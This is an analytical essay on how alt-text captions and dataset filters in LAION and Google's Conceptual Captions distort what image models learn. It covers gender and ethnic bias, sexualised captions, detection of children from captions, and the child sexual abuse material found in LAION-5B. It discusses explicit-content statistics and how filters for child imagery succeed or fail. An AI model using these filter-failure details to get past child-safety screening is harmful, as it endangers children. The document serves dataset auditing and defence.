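Among images with faces, however, filtering widened the gender gap. Images with a face labeled male outnumbered those with a face labeled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which groups that are already rare in the pool lose a larger share of their images, exclusion amplification.

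Below about age 20, images of girls and young women were more common than those of boys and young men, and they passed the filters more often. Above that age, the filters favored images of men. Images of older women and younger men were therefore filtered out most. A model trained on the filtered data would learn "woman" from a younger set of faces than the unfiltered web provides, assuming the captions of these images use the word at all.

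Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the average rate, even though images of female faces passed slightly less often than images of male ones. Part of the reason is that these words are English. Product titles may also contribute, since a title such as "women's running shoes" contains the word but usually describes a picture without a face. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis because these words mostly described clothes, but they kept "women".

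They also found that "girl", "queen" and "valentines" pass the filter more often alongside terms for women, while "person", "career" and "technology" pass more often alongside terms for men. If the filter favors "girl" in captions about women, it reinforces the loose use of the word that stock agencies already allow.

Several other groups fared differently as well:

- Captions with an Asian or Latin American identity word passed more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men.
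- When the team grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set, those closest to Asian faces passed least often, followed by White, Latino and Black faces.
- Websites with non-Western country domains mostly had low pass rates, and the gap narrowed but did not always disappear when the team looked only at English captions.

The match filter removed most sexually explicit captions, although nobody designed it to do so. Safety filters had already removed the pairs they flagged from CommonPool, but Hong and colleagues still found 4,104 pairs from websites that Cloudflare classifies as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable. About a quarter of these passed the match filter. Of the 211 pairs with explicit text, only 11 passed. Five of the explicit captions contained words like "teen" and "schoolgirl". Extrapolating to the full pool suggests that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit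 captions would pass the filter.

These are all correlations. Face software makes more mistakes for some groups than others, and a group may have a low pass rate because its images appear on websites with poor alt text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the disparities matter whatever their cause, since models learn from the data that remains. That is right for concept boundaries, though the cause would matter a lot to anyone trying to fix the filter.

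### Google's stricter pipeline

LAION could have done more to check its text. Google had already built a dataset called Conceptual Captions from alt text in 2018, with about 3.3 million pairs. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) describes the pipeline:

1. An image filter checked size, shape, file format and offensive content.
2. A text filter checked language, capitalization, word frequency, parts of speech, sentiment and adult content, and rejected captions with certain unwanted phrases.
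3. A joint filter used Google's image recognition software to tag each image, and compared the tags with the words in the caption.
4. A final step rewrote the captions, replacing names with general terms, deleting dates and masking digits.

Birhane and colleagues quote discard rates of more than 65% for the image filter and 60% for the joint filter.

LAION lacked the text filter. A part-of-speech check can detect that a caption is a string of nouns, which a similarity score cannot, and it would probably have removed the stuffed puppy caption. The joint filter improves less on LAION's method, because a caption can share a word with the image tags and still contain false words.

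Google's rewriting removed the names of people and places, and some words for nationality, along with the product names. *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) gives the example of a caption about Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Tennessee, which became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Another caption lost the detail that a worker clearing debris was Pakistani. According to *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019), at least two of three raters judged 90.3% of a sample of about 4,000 rewritten captions to be good. But a model trained on these captions cannot learn what Timberlake looks like. Google accepted more omission to get less over-extension.

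Google's *Conceptual Captions*, which was filtered more strictly, is hundreds of times smaller than LAION's English dataset. Google relaxed the rules for *Conceptual 12M* and later trained ALIGN on over a billion pairs without the elaborate cleaning. Birhane and colleagues call the reasoning "scale beats noise": with enough data, the wrong captions average out. This works for random errors, but not for captioning habits that sellers share.

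Cost was the other attraction. LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would pay for at least another billion pairs.

### A filter that ignores the caption

The developers of Stable Diffusion also selected images by an aesthetic score. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the model that produces this score, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The predictor takes CLIP's vector for the image and predicts how people would rate the picture from 1 to 10, without using the caption.

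Even so, the filter affects words. Taylor and colleagues compared captions across about 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5 with those in the top subset, which has roughly 625,000 images scoring 6.5 or more. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of a ratio:

PMI = log [p(*w* | top subset) / p(*w*)]

A positive value means the word is more common in the top subset than in the whole collection. Of the identity words tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest values, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common than expected.

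Because the predictor does not use the text, it cannot rank one caption above another for the same picture. In the formula for concept boundaries, filtering with it changes p(image), the mix of pictures, but not p(*w* | image). The word "woman" still applies to the same images, but a model trains mostly on the ones that score well. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor gives higher scores to realistic portraits, landscapes and city views. About 60% of its training images were photos from an online photography contest, and most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by a small group of enthusiasts. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the design partly by personal taste.

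Selecting by score also changes the mix of sources. Shops, stock agencies and web hosts dominate the 25 largest sources of the full collection. In the top subset, many of those places go to sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. A developer who trains on the top subset probably gets fewer shop captions, although many of the artists are also selling their work.

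The top subset is so small that rare words hardly appear in it. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of its captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

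## Sexual words in LAION-400M captions

A caption can be accurate, pass the match filter and still teach a model a misleading meaning, if the word in it turns up mostly on one kind of website. Pornography is the best-documented example. When LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021, it also put up a web page for searching the dataset's 414 million English pairs, and users soon noticed that harmless queries brought up sexual and violent images. Birhane and colleagues, who also devised the astronaut captions, tried the page that September with words that have no sexual meaning of their own. These included:

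- "big" and "small"
- "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman"
- "Aunty", "Mummy", "Maa" (mother in Hindi) and "Abuela" (grandmother in Spanish)

Each of these queries returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. The audit shows blurred screenshots of the results but doesn't give the share of sexual images for each word.

### Everyday words as search categories

Birhane and colleagues think that people write poor alt text mainly to attract search engines. They report that "mom", "nun", "sister" and "daddy" appear frequently in the captions of sexually explicit images. They did not measure how much of this text people wrote for search engines.

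The likely explanation, which the audit did not test, is that adult sites put everyday words in titles and alt text to attract searches. Visitors search these sites by category, and many categories describe performers by nationality, ethnicity, costume or a supposed family role. People who post ordinary family photos rarely write alt text, and few would think to include "aunty".

Suppose a dataset has a million image-caption pairs, of which 10,000 come from adult sites. The word "Latina" appears in 200 (2%) of the captions from these sites. Another 5,000 pairs show Latina women in everyday settings, but only 100 (2%) of those captions include the word. Adult sites then supply two-thirds of all "Latina" captions, although they supply only 1% of the dataset. If all 5,000 everyday photos had the word in their captions, the adult sites' share would be about 4%.

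None of the captions in this example is false, but the model still learns a distorted meaning of the word, mainly because captions of ordinary photos leave it out rather than because other captions apply it too broadly.

The mechanism also doesn't require adult sites to dominate the web. Birhane and colleagues write that most downloadable images with alt text are pornographic, but they give no figures. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) reports a manual check in which only 12 of 3,456 pairs were sexual. The match filter had probably removed some sexual pairs beforehand, but it is unlikely to have removed nearly all of them while leaving the rest of the web mostly intact.

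Safiya Noble found that for years the first Google result for "Black girls" was a pornographic website, as Salvaggio recounts in *Critical Topics*, a course on AI images. After Noble's research, Google changed its ranking, but this did not change the pages that crawlers collect. When Salvaggio searched LAION for the same words, the results were still pornographic, even with the safe-search filter on. A search for "girl" alone returned portraits of white children and no pornography.

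### Counting the captions

Search results alone don't show that captions are the cause. LAION's search page uses CLIP to turn the query into a vector and looks for pairs with similar vectors, so an image can appear even if its caption lacks the query word. CLIP may have learned sexual associations from its own training data. Birhane and colleagues point to a unit in one version of CLIP that responds most strongly to sexual pictures and text, which suggests that OpenAI had not filtered all such material from the training data.

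They therefore turned to the text and collected every caption containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Nun" or "Latina". They flagged an image-caption pair if the caption or the image's web address contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "sex", "rape", a swear word and a row of x's. They then looked up the NSFW tag that LAION had assigned to each flagged pair.

| Word | Captions | Flagged by the seven terms | Of these, tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
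|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

These percentages don't measure the share of pornography, because "hot" and "adult" are also common in harmless commercial text. For example, a costume shop's caption for an "adult nun costume" would add to the count for "Nun".

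The list catches more harmless text when it matches substrings instead of whole words. A substring match on "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel", and "sex" would match "unisex" and "rape" would match "grape". Web addresses make this worse, because many image addresses contain the word "photo".

Birhane and colleagues describe their search for "Desi" and the other words only as a "simple string-match" and link no code for the count. A substring match on "Desi" would also find "design", so it would return over 400,000 matches if even one caption in a thousand contained that word. They report 34,516, so they almost certainly restricted that search in some way, perhaps to whole words. It is unknown whether they did the same for the seven terms. Web addresses seldom have spaces between words, so a plain substring check would have been the easiest way to search them.

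### A weak tag or a broad word list

The word list flagged 11,782 "Desi" pairs, but LAION had tagged only 164 of them (1.4%) as "NSFW". Either the tag missed a lot of sexual content or the list flagged a lot of harmless content. Birhane and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence that the tag is unreliable.

The tag does not depend on the caption. According to Schuhmann, LAION's software compared each image's CLIP vector with the vectors of a list of categories. Most categories were harmless, such as "selfie" and "landscape", but some were sexual. The software tagged the image-caption pair "NSFW" if the two closest categories were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

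Schuhmann describes the tag as conservative, meaning that it should miss little but raise more false alarms. In the hand check, it did raise many false alarms, but it also missed most of the sexual pairs. It caught 4 of the 12, a true positive rate of 33%, and wrongly flagged 73 of the other 3,444 pairs, a false positive rate of 2%. Its precision was 5%. With just 12 sexual pairs in the sample, the true positive rate for the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Schuhmann concluded that the tag's errors did not matter because sexual content made up under 1% of the dataset. That figure is an average over all captions, and the rate among captions containing a particular word can be much higher.

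These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the flagged "Desi" pairs are really sexual. If that number is *S*, the tag should fire on about:

0.33 × *S* + 0.02 × (11,782 − *S*)

If "UNSURE" counts as firing, the tag fired on 2,455 pairs, and *S* is about 7,000, or 60% of the flagged pairs. If only "NSFW" counts, the tag fired on 164 pairs, fewer than false alarms alone would produce, so the best estimate of *S* is zero. Schuhmann does not specify which definition the hand check used. Even under the first definition, uncertainty in the true positive rate means the estimate could range from about 30% to 100% of the flagged pairs. The calculation also assumes that the tag works as well on these images as on a random sample.

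The other two words make a stronger case for the word list. LAION tagged 62% of the flagged "Latina" pairs, 41% of the flagged "Nun" pairs and 21% of the flagged "Desi" pairs as "NSFW" or "UNSURE". In the hand-checked sample, it tagged 2% of pairs, or fewer if "UNSURE" didn't count there. If the list had mainly caught words like "photo", the flagged pairs should closely resemble the rest of the dataset. But they may differ because they show more women, whom CLIP might place close to a sexual category more often. The audit gives no tags for the unflagged "Latina" captions, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

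Three checks would help to separate the two readings:

1. Count the matches for each of the seven terms separately. If most of the "Desi" matches come from "hot" alone, the 34.1% means little, while matches for "porn" in the web address would show that the image came from an adult site.
2. Run the same list on captions with an unrelated word, such as "teapot", to learn how often it flags harmless text.
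3. Have people look at a few hundred of the flagged images. A random sample of 400 would give the share of sexual images to within about five percentage points.

The first two checks need only captions and web addresses, so nobody would have to look at an image.

The tag and the list could also both be correct for the same pair if the caption misdescribes the image. A gossip site might put "hot" and "sexy" in the caption of an ordinary portrait of a film actress because those words attract visitors. The "UNLIKELY" tag would then be accurate for the image, and the list would correctly flag the text as sexual.

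### Harmless images with sexual tags

Birhane and colleagues bookmarked harmless-looking images that had come up alongside sexual terms, then retrieved the originals from the dataset. Many of the captions described the image but added sexual or offensive tags. In the most disturbing cases, ordinary photos of schoolgirls had alt text full of terms that sexual predators search for.

Like the Ducati caption, these captions give a correct description, then add words that seem meant to attract search traffic. This error, over-extension, may do more harm here than the furniture terms did, because sexual terms on photos of people are more likely to form a pattern that a model can learn.

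Birhane and colleagues present a collage of examples but don't give a rate. LAION checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found three bad captions, or 0.09%. Schuhmann called the matching excellent but didn't define a bad caption, and the checkers may have accepted good descriptions with a few stray tags. Even at 0.09%, the dataset would contain about 360,000 bad captions.

An image-based filter does not remove these pairs. A developer who keeps only images tagged "UNLIKELY" keeps the harmless photo and its sexual text, and the model trains on both. *Into the LAION's Den*, a later audit, reports that filtering by image-based NSFW values left some harmful alt text in the data. A caption-based filter removes the sexual text but also deletes the harmless photo.

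LAION combined image and text in one filter, which deleted pairs already tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if their captions contained words related to children or teenagers. A harmless school photo would normally be tagged "UNLIKELY", so the filter would not apply to it, whatever its caption.

Birhane and colleagues suggest filtering images and text jointly, as Google did for Conceptual Captions. For harmless images with sexual tags, it might be best to keep the image and replace the text.

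### Queer identity terms

Filtering out sexual content can also remove much of what a dataset contains about a group of people. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) use LAION-400M as one of two worked examples in *SoUnD Framework*, a Google Research paper on analyzing how datasets represent people. They searched the text for social identity terms, sorted it into topics with one classifier, and used another to detect sexual content in the images. This is a better method than a list of seven terms, though they don't report how accurate the classifiers were.

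Sexual topics were prominent among those most strongly associated with terms for sexual identities, including "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". Díaz and colleagues take this to mean that the term refers to a subgenre of pornographic videos. The topic classifier may also have put text about any sexual orientation into that category.

If their reading is right, "heterosexuality" is a good example of omission. Hardly anyone captions a wedding photo "heterosexual couple", so the word appears mainly on websites that sort their content by sexual orientation. "Gay" and "lesbian" appear in ordinary captions, but Hong and colleagues found that captions with words for LGBTQ+ people were less likely than others to pass a filter for how well captions match their images.

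Díaz and colleagues warn that removing sexual content could remove nearly half of the instances of some identity terms. The remaining captions would represent the terms' meanings more fairly, but the terms would appear only about half as often in the training data. The researchers suggest adding other examples to make up for the loss, or keeping the sexual captions and labeling them so that a model can learn to recognize such content without producing it by default. They did not train a model, so they could not test how either choice would affect generated images.

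### Kissing couples in DALL-E 2

A filter can also make a model's images differ from what the captions would predict. *How to Read an AI Image* (Salvaggio, 2023) proposes working backward from generated images to the data and decisions behind them. In one case study, Salvaggio asked DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image model, for photographs of humans kissing and compared nine results. All of them showed a man and a woman, and the kisses looked hesitant, as if something invisible separated the faces.

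DALL-E 2's training data is not public, so Salvaggio searched LAION as a substitute. The query "photograph of humans kissing" returned stock photos of actors posing, which might explain some of the stiffness. But "kissing" alone returned almost exclusively women kissing women, which Salvaggio attributes to the amount of pornography on the web. If DALL-E 2 had learned from similar data without a filter, it should have generated female couples more often than it did.

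Salvaggio's preferred explanation is OpenAI's content filter. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data, and its audit found that the first version of this filter reduced the number of women in generated images overall. OpenAI then adjusted the filter. According to the updated *How to Read an AI Image* on Salvaggio's website, Cybernetic Forests, as of 2023 DALL-E 2 would generate an image of two men kissing, but a request for two women kissing triggered a warning about explicit content.

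The study contains no evidence that captions caused the missing couples. It compares one company's model with another organization's dataset, and Salvaggio chose the nine images because they were notable, to raise questions rather than produce statistics. The warning does suggest one way captions could have contributed. If adult sites supply most of the web's text about women kissing, a filter trained on that text would treat an innocent request as sexual. But OpenAI could equally have written a rule by hand.

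Later versions of DALL-E 2 produced more varied couples because OpenAI began adding words such as "gay" or "Asian" to users' prompts without telling them. This changes the prompts but not the model's concept boundary for "kissing".

### Women by country in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion allows a closer comparison because its training data came from LAION. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) studied which nationalities and genders Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts as typical. They generated 50 images from each prompt (for example, "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru"). In the process, they noticed that the model's safety filter was replacing some images with black squares, especially for women from Latin America.

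A detector scored the images in five categories, including "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.63 for Peru and 0.62 for Mexico. It was 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States, 0.28 for Egypt and 0.16 for the United Kingdom (0.11 elsewhere in the paper). Images from the prompts for men averaged 0.04. The safety filter blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, which probably lowered the scores for those countries.

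Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model sexualizes women of color. Their scores support this for Latin America, but less consistently elsewhere. Women from Egypt scored lower than women from the United States, and women from Ethiopia and Japan, at 0.14 and 0.13, scored about the same as British women. The sizes of the scores may also be unreliable, because the detector is supposed to return probabilities for its five categories, yet the averages for Colombia, 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", add up to more than 1.

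The Latin American result would be expected if "Latina" is largely an adult-site category in the training data, but Ghosh and Caliskan did not test this. Their prompts named countries and never used the word "Latina", and they did not count captions. They write that the result partly reflects bias in LAION's data but that they cannot attribute it to the dataset alone. Truthful captions could also produce the result if, for example, beauty pageant photos make up a large share of the images captioned with "Venezuela" and "woman".

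A follow-up, *I don't see myself represented here at all* by Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, asked people what they thought of images generated from the same set of prompts. It involved 133 crowdworkers and 14 interviews with users of Stable Diffusion, many of whom found the depictions of their own identities stereotyped or dehumanizing. These responses are evidence of the harm, but they don't identify its source in the data.

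### Linking caption words to generated images

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, came closer to connecting captions with outputs, although they studied gender and not sexual content. They used software to find the people in all the LAION-400M images they could still download and to label each person's apparent gender. For a word *w*, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they then calculated:

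share of women = images of women with *w* in the caption / images of women or men with *w* in the caption

They left out images that showed both men and women. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate images for each word and calculated the share of women in them. The share of women in the dataset predicted the share in the generated images fairly well, with a linear fit explaining 64% of the variation across words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. In CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in gender bias, depending on the test images.

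This is still a correlation. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume is similar to LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different web data and could have contributed some of the same associations. Even so, the pairing of words and people in the training data would be unlikely to predict the output this well without influencing it.

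The method has not yet produced results for "Latina" or "Desi". Girrbach and colleagues also tried to predict racial bias, but their results were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words they were testing with images of non-white people. Sexual content may be easier to study. For each word, one could measure the share of sexual images, instead of the share of women, in both the dataset and the model's output. Girrbach and colleagues required at least 100 captions per word, and "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" each have more than 16,000.

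## Age words and the detection of children from captions

A text-to-image model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two, even if it was never trained on a picture of abuse. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these organizations' recommendations. With billions of pictures to check, the method that takes the least computation is to search the captions for words such as "child", "girl" and "boy".

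A filter that looks for age words in captions makes two kinds of mistakes. It flags some pictures without children because caption writers also use these words for adults and things (over-extension), and it misses many pictures of children because their captions leave the words out (omission). Researchers have measured omission directly. There is less evidence on over-extension, and very little of it concerns commercial captions.

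### Women called "girls"

The word "girl" can correctly refer to a woman. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) quotes a Wikipedia definition under which "girl" can also mean a young woman or a daughter, and can be a term of endearment between adult friends. The words "girl" and "woman" each combine gender and age, but annotators for that paper recorded perceived gender and perceived age range separately when they relabeled the people in 100,000 photos.

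Sellers use age words loosely too. Shutterstock approved a portrait tagged both "adult" and "girl", and fashion shops sell "boyfriend jeans" to women. But no study appears to have counted how often "girl" or "boy" refers to an adult in stock or fashion text. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists calling Black men "boys" as one way a caption can demean people. It mainly studies captions written by software, so it can't show how sellers use these words.

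### Ten thousand labeled pairs

Measuring how well captions reveal children requires someone to look at the images. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, did this for 10,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, Google's dataset of cleaned alt text. They ran an object detector over the 2.27 million images that were still online, kept the 42% showing people, including drawings, statues and partly visible bodies, and drew a random sample from those.

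Two of the researchers labeled every picture without using its caption, which might be wrong. They counted a picture as showing a child if at least one person in it looked more likely than not to be under 18. They found children in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262. They could not agree on the other 63 and left them out.

Kireev and colleagues then gave the captions to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked whether each one referred to a child. The model flagged 45.9% of the pictures with children and 3.3% of the others. That is about 769 correct flags and 273 false ones, a precision of 74%.

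Precision would be lower for the whole of Conceptual Captions, where only about 7% of pictures show a child. If both rates stayed the same, about half of the flagged pictures would show a child.

Some of the missed captions do point to children. One describes a "group of high school students standing by locker", and another mentions boys and a girl rolling a giant snowball. These were the language model's errors, and a better model might avoid them. "Happy family on the beach" is less clear, since everyone in a family can be an adult.

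Other captions give no hint that the picture includes a child. One is about athletes racing at national trials, one about an actor at a premiere, and one about a humpback whale washed up on a beach. Nobody describing a stranded whale would think to mention a child standing nearby, so even careful writers will often leave such children out.

The false alarms also come from ordinary captions, including ones that mention a "baby bump", something "every kid should see", and a "loft with twins", which probably means twin beds. None of these looks like keyword stuffing, but Google's text filter had probably removed most stuffed captions from the dataset.

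Kireev and colleagues also tried Amazon Rekognition Image, a commercial service that estimates an age range for every face it finds. They flagged a picture if the lower end of any range was below 18. This caught 64.1% of the pictures with children, with 5.1% false positives. When they flagged a picture if either the service or the language model detected a child, they caught 75.3%, with 8.2% false positives.

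The captions brought that improvement with fewer false positives than a higher age threshold for faces would have. Raising the threshold until the service alone caught 74.9% of the pictures of children would have increased its false positive rate more than fivefold, to about 28%. No threshold could have caught more than 84.5%, because the service detected no face in the rest. The captions caught another 11.2% of all the pictures of children, nearly a third of those the service had missed. In many of these, the caption mentions a child whose face is hidden. Together, the two methods still missed about a quarter of the pictures.

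### Word lists and substrings

A language model takes several seconds per caption, which is slow for a dataset of billions, while matching captions against a word list takes less than a millisecond. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 detectors, including both of these approaches and image-based methods. They used the same 10,000 pairs and another 2,000 from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had detected a human face. Of those 2,000 pictures, 237 show a child, 1,748 do not, and 15 were disputed.

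They built three lists from dictionaries and their own additions:

- "child" and "children" only
- 211 terms that usually refer to someone under 18, such as "girl", "baby" and "teen", including common misspellings
- 556 terms, which adds words with other meanings, such as "munchkin", "son" and "young woman"

They tried each list with both whole-word and substring matching. Substring matching finds "children" inside "grandchildren", but it also finds "brat" inside "celebration".

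| Method | Conceptual Captions: caught | Precision | LAION-Face: caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "child" and "children", whole words | 10.6% | 88.1% | 5.5% | 59.1% |
| 211 terms, whole words | 39.5% | 69.0% | 28.3% | 58.8% |
| 211 terms, substrings | 40.9% | 54.5% | 28.7% | 44.4% |
| 556 terms, whole words | 46.0% | 58.3% | 32.5% | 51.3% |
| Language model, answer only | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
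| Language model, explanation first | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 56.5% |

The row for 211 terms in whole words is the most useful for judging how people use age words. Most pictures of children have none of these common terms in their captions, 60% in the Conceptual Captions sample and 72% in LAION-Face. Only 3.6% and 2.7% of pictures without a child have one, so omission is the more frequent error per picture. But pictures without children are so much more numerous that they still account for 31% of the captions with these terms in one sample and 41% in the other.

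This is the best available evidence of over-extension, but it is indirect. The 31% and 41% probably include women called "girls", but also baby bumps and children who are mentioned without being in the frame. The drop in precision from 88.1% to 69.0% in Conceptual Captions suggests that people use "girl", "boy" and "baby" more loosely than "child". There was no such drop in LAION-Face, but only 22 captions there contained "child" or "children".

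Precision is lower in LAION-Face than in Conceptual Captions because fewer of the pictures show children. If children were as common in LAION-Face as in the other sample, the 211-term list would have a precision of about 68% there, almost the same as in Conceptual Captions. This sample is therefore no evidence that raw alt text, with all its commercial captions, uses age words more loosely than Google's cleaned captions. It can't show whether the same is true of shop captions, because a photo of a baby blanket or a pair of girls' shoes usually has no face in it, so LAION-Face would leave it out.

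A rough calculation suggests that many captions with words for children belong to pictures without a child. Before drawing their sample, Kireev and colleagues found seven common words for children, or their plurals, in 5.3% of all the captions in Conceptual Captions. A child appears in 7% of the pictures, but even the 211-term list matches only about 40% of the captions for those pictures, which is less than 3% of the dataset. Nearly half of the captions with the seven words must therefore belong to pictures without a child, unless the object detector missed many children. The 5.3% and 7% totals are close because these captions nearly offset the pictures of children whose captions lack the words.

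### What substring matching adds

Matching the 556 terms as substrings instead of whole words raised recall on LAION-Face from 32.5% to 37.6% but halved precision to 25.6%. It caught about 12 more pictures with children and wrongly flagged about 186 more without children. Flagging the same number of the remaining pictures at random would have caught about 17 with children, so in this sample the extra matches were no better than random selection at finding children.

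Such accidents are likely with this list because "son" is part of "person", "lad" is part of "lady", and "tad" is part of "stadium". Even the 211-term list would flag the Shutterstock couple holding cups, because "boyfriend" contains "boy".

The detector that caught the most children in the Conceptual Captions sample combined substring matching against the 556-term list with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Creţu and colleagues showed LLaVA each picture with its caption and asked whether the picture contained a child. LLaVA alone caught 89.8% of the pictures of children, with a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding the list raised these rates to 93.9% and 35.0%, which means about 69 more pictures of children caught and about 1,800 more false positives.

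Google replaced names with "person" and similar terms, which probably made this worse because "person" contains "son". On LAION-Face, which leaves names in, the same combination wrongly flagged only 18.1%.

Creţu and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they wanted to miss as few children as possible. That is a defensible choice for a safety filter, but even a 94% detection rate would leave millions of children's pictures in a dataset of billions. Creţu and colleagues also explain why another team's 99% figure for a similar image-based model may be too high. That team tested only on pictures of children whose captions contained words such as "children" and "family". This excluded pictures whose captions lacked such words, including many in which the child is hard to notice.

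### Why rougher captions worked better

Kireev and colleagues expected captions to be less useful for identifying children in noisier data than in Conceptual Captions. All the word lists did identify a smaller share of the children in LAION-Face. But the language model, when prompted to explain its reasoning before answering, identified a larger share there, 67.5% compared with 58.8% in Conceptual Captions.

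The reversal appeared only when the model was also asked to explain its answer. When Creţu and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the model did about equally well on both samples, with 57.0% and 58.6%. The 67.5% is based on only 237 pictures of children in LAION-Face, which gives it a margin of error of about six points. The gap could therefore be considerably smaller than measured, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

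Part of the reason may be that every LAION-Face picture has a detectable face, so a child in it is more likely to be the subject rather than a bystander. But that should have helped the word lists too, and they did worse.

Differences in the caption text may better explain why reasoning before answering added about ten points on LAION-Face and almost nothing on Conceptual Captions. Google removed names and dates from Conceptual Captions, while raw alt text still has them. If a caption names a child actor or a school team, a language model may be able to infer that the picture shows a child even without an age word. Creţu and colleagues did not test this idea, but someone could by replacing the names in the LAION-Face captions and running the same question again.

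The wording of the question also affects the detection rate. Kireev and colleagues had asked whether the *caption* refers to a child, and caught 45.9% in Conceptual Captions. Creţu and colleagues asked whether the *picture* more likely than not contains one, and caught 58.6%, although false positives rose from 3.3% to 6.2%. A caption about high school students implies children without mentioning any, so it counts under the second question but perhaps not under the first.

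### Older mothers

A filter's false alarms also remove pictures without children from the training data. Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. Their filter, which combined LLaVA with substring matching on the 556 terms, removed 27% of each dataset. Judging by the filter's catch rate, only about a quarter of the pictures removed from Conceptual Captions would have shown a child.

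Filtering gave limited protection against misuse, and it changed what the models drew for other words. For "mother", raters judged the women pictured to be about 12 years older after filtering on Conceptual Captions and about 9 years older after filtering on LAION-Face. The paper's introduction also mentions trouble generating young women for the word "woman", but the detailed results show no significant change in age for that word in either dataset. On LAION-Face, filtered models produced more paintings and other stylized pictures for both words. They also had more trouble with "playground", presumably because most playground photos with a visible face show a child.

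Some of this would happen even with a perfect filter. Young mothers often appear in photos with their children, so removing the children removes the mothers too. To find out how much false positives contributed, Creţu and colleagues trained further models with more precise filters. On LAION-Face, they changed only the matching rule, from substrings to whole words. The filter caught 86.1% of the children instead of 87.3%, but its false positives fell from 18.1% to 7.8%. The generated mothers were then about 3 years older than without filtering, which is not a significant difference, and the generated pictures for "woman" were no longer significantly more stylized.

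Only the rule for reading the captions changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that the handling of caption text can move a concept boundary. But it comes from a single comparison with 50 generated pictures per word, and Conceptual Captions gave a different result. There, the more precise filter replaced the word list with the language model, and the mothers in the generated pictures were still about 14 years older. In that dataset, removing actual pictures of children seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

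### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION's filters for the most serious material relied partly on age words. One rule deleted suspected sexual images with child-related captions. Schuhmann describes a second rule that deleted suspected sexual images if CLIP placed them close to categories for children or teenagers, whatever the caption, so it could catch images whose captions contained no age word.

Neither rule caught everything. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report, Thiel (2023) found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the links in LAION-5B. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had tipped Thiel off after seeing suspicious keywords in the captions of some images.

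Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that this first sample produced no matches with known abuse images. His team then chose new samples using keywords and LAION's own scores for sexual content, and some of those matched. The rest of the work relied on the images. The team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, then used the CLIP vectors of confirmed matches to find similar pictures. The researchers did not look at the pictures, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, verified them.

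*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that the team found more than 3,200 suspected images and that outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew its datasets the day before the team's report came out. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's keywords had removed some material, but that some of the keywords made little sense. These included legal terms, which people who post such images would not use and which do not describe anything a model can recognize in a picture. Thiel thought that checking image fingerprints with a child-safety organization during the crawl would have removed every known image.

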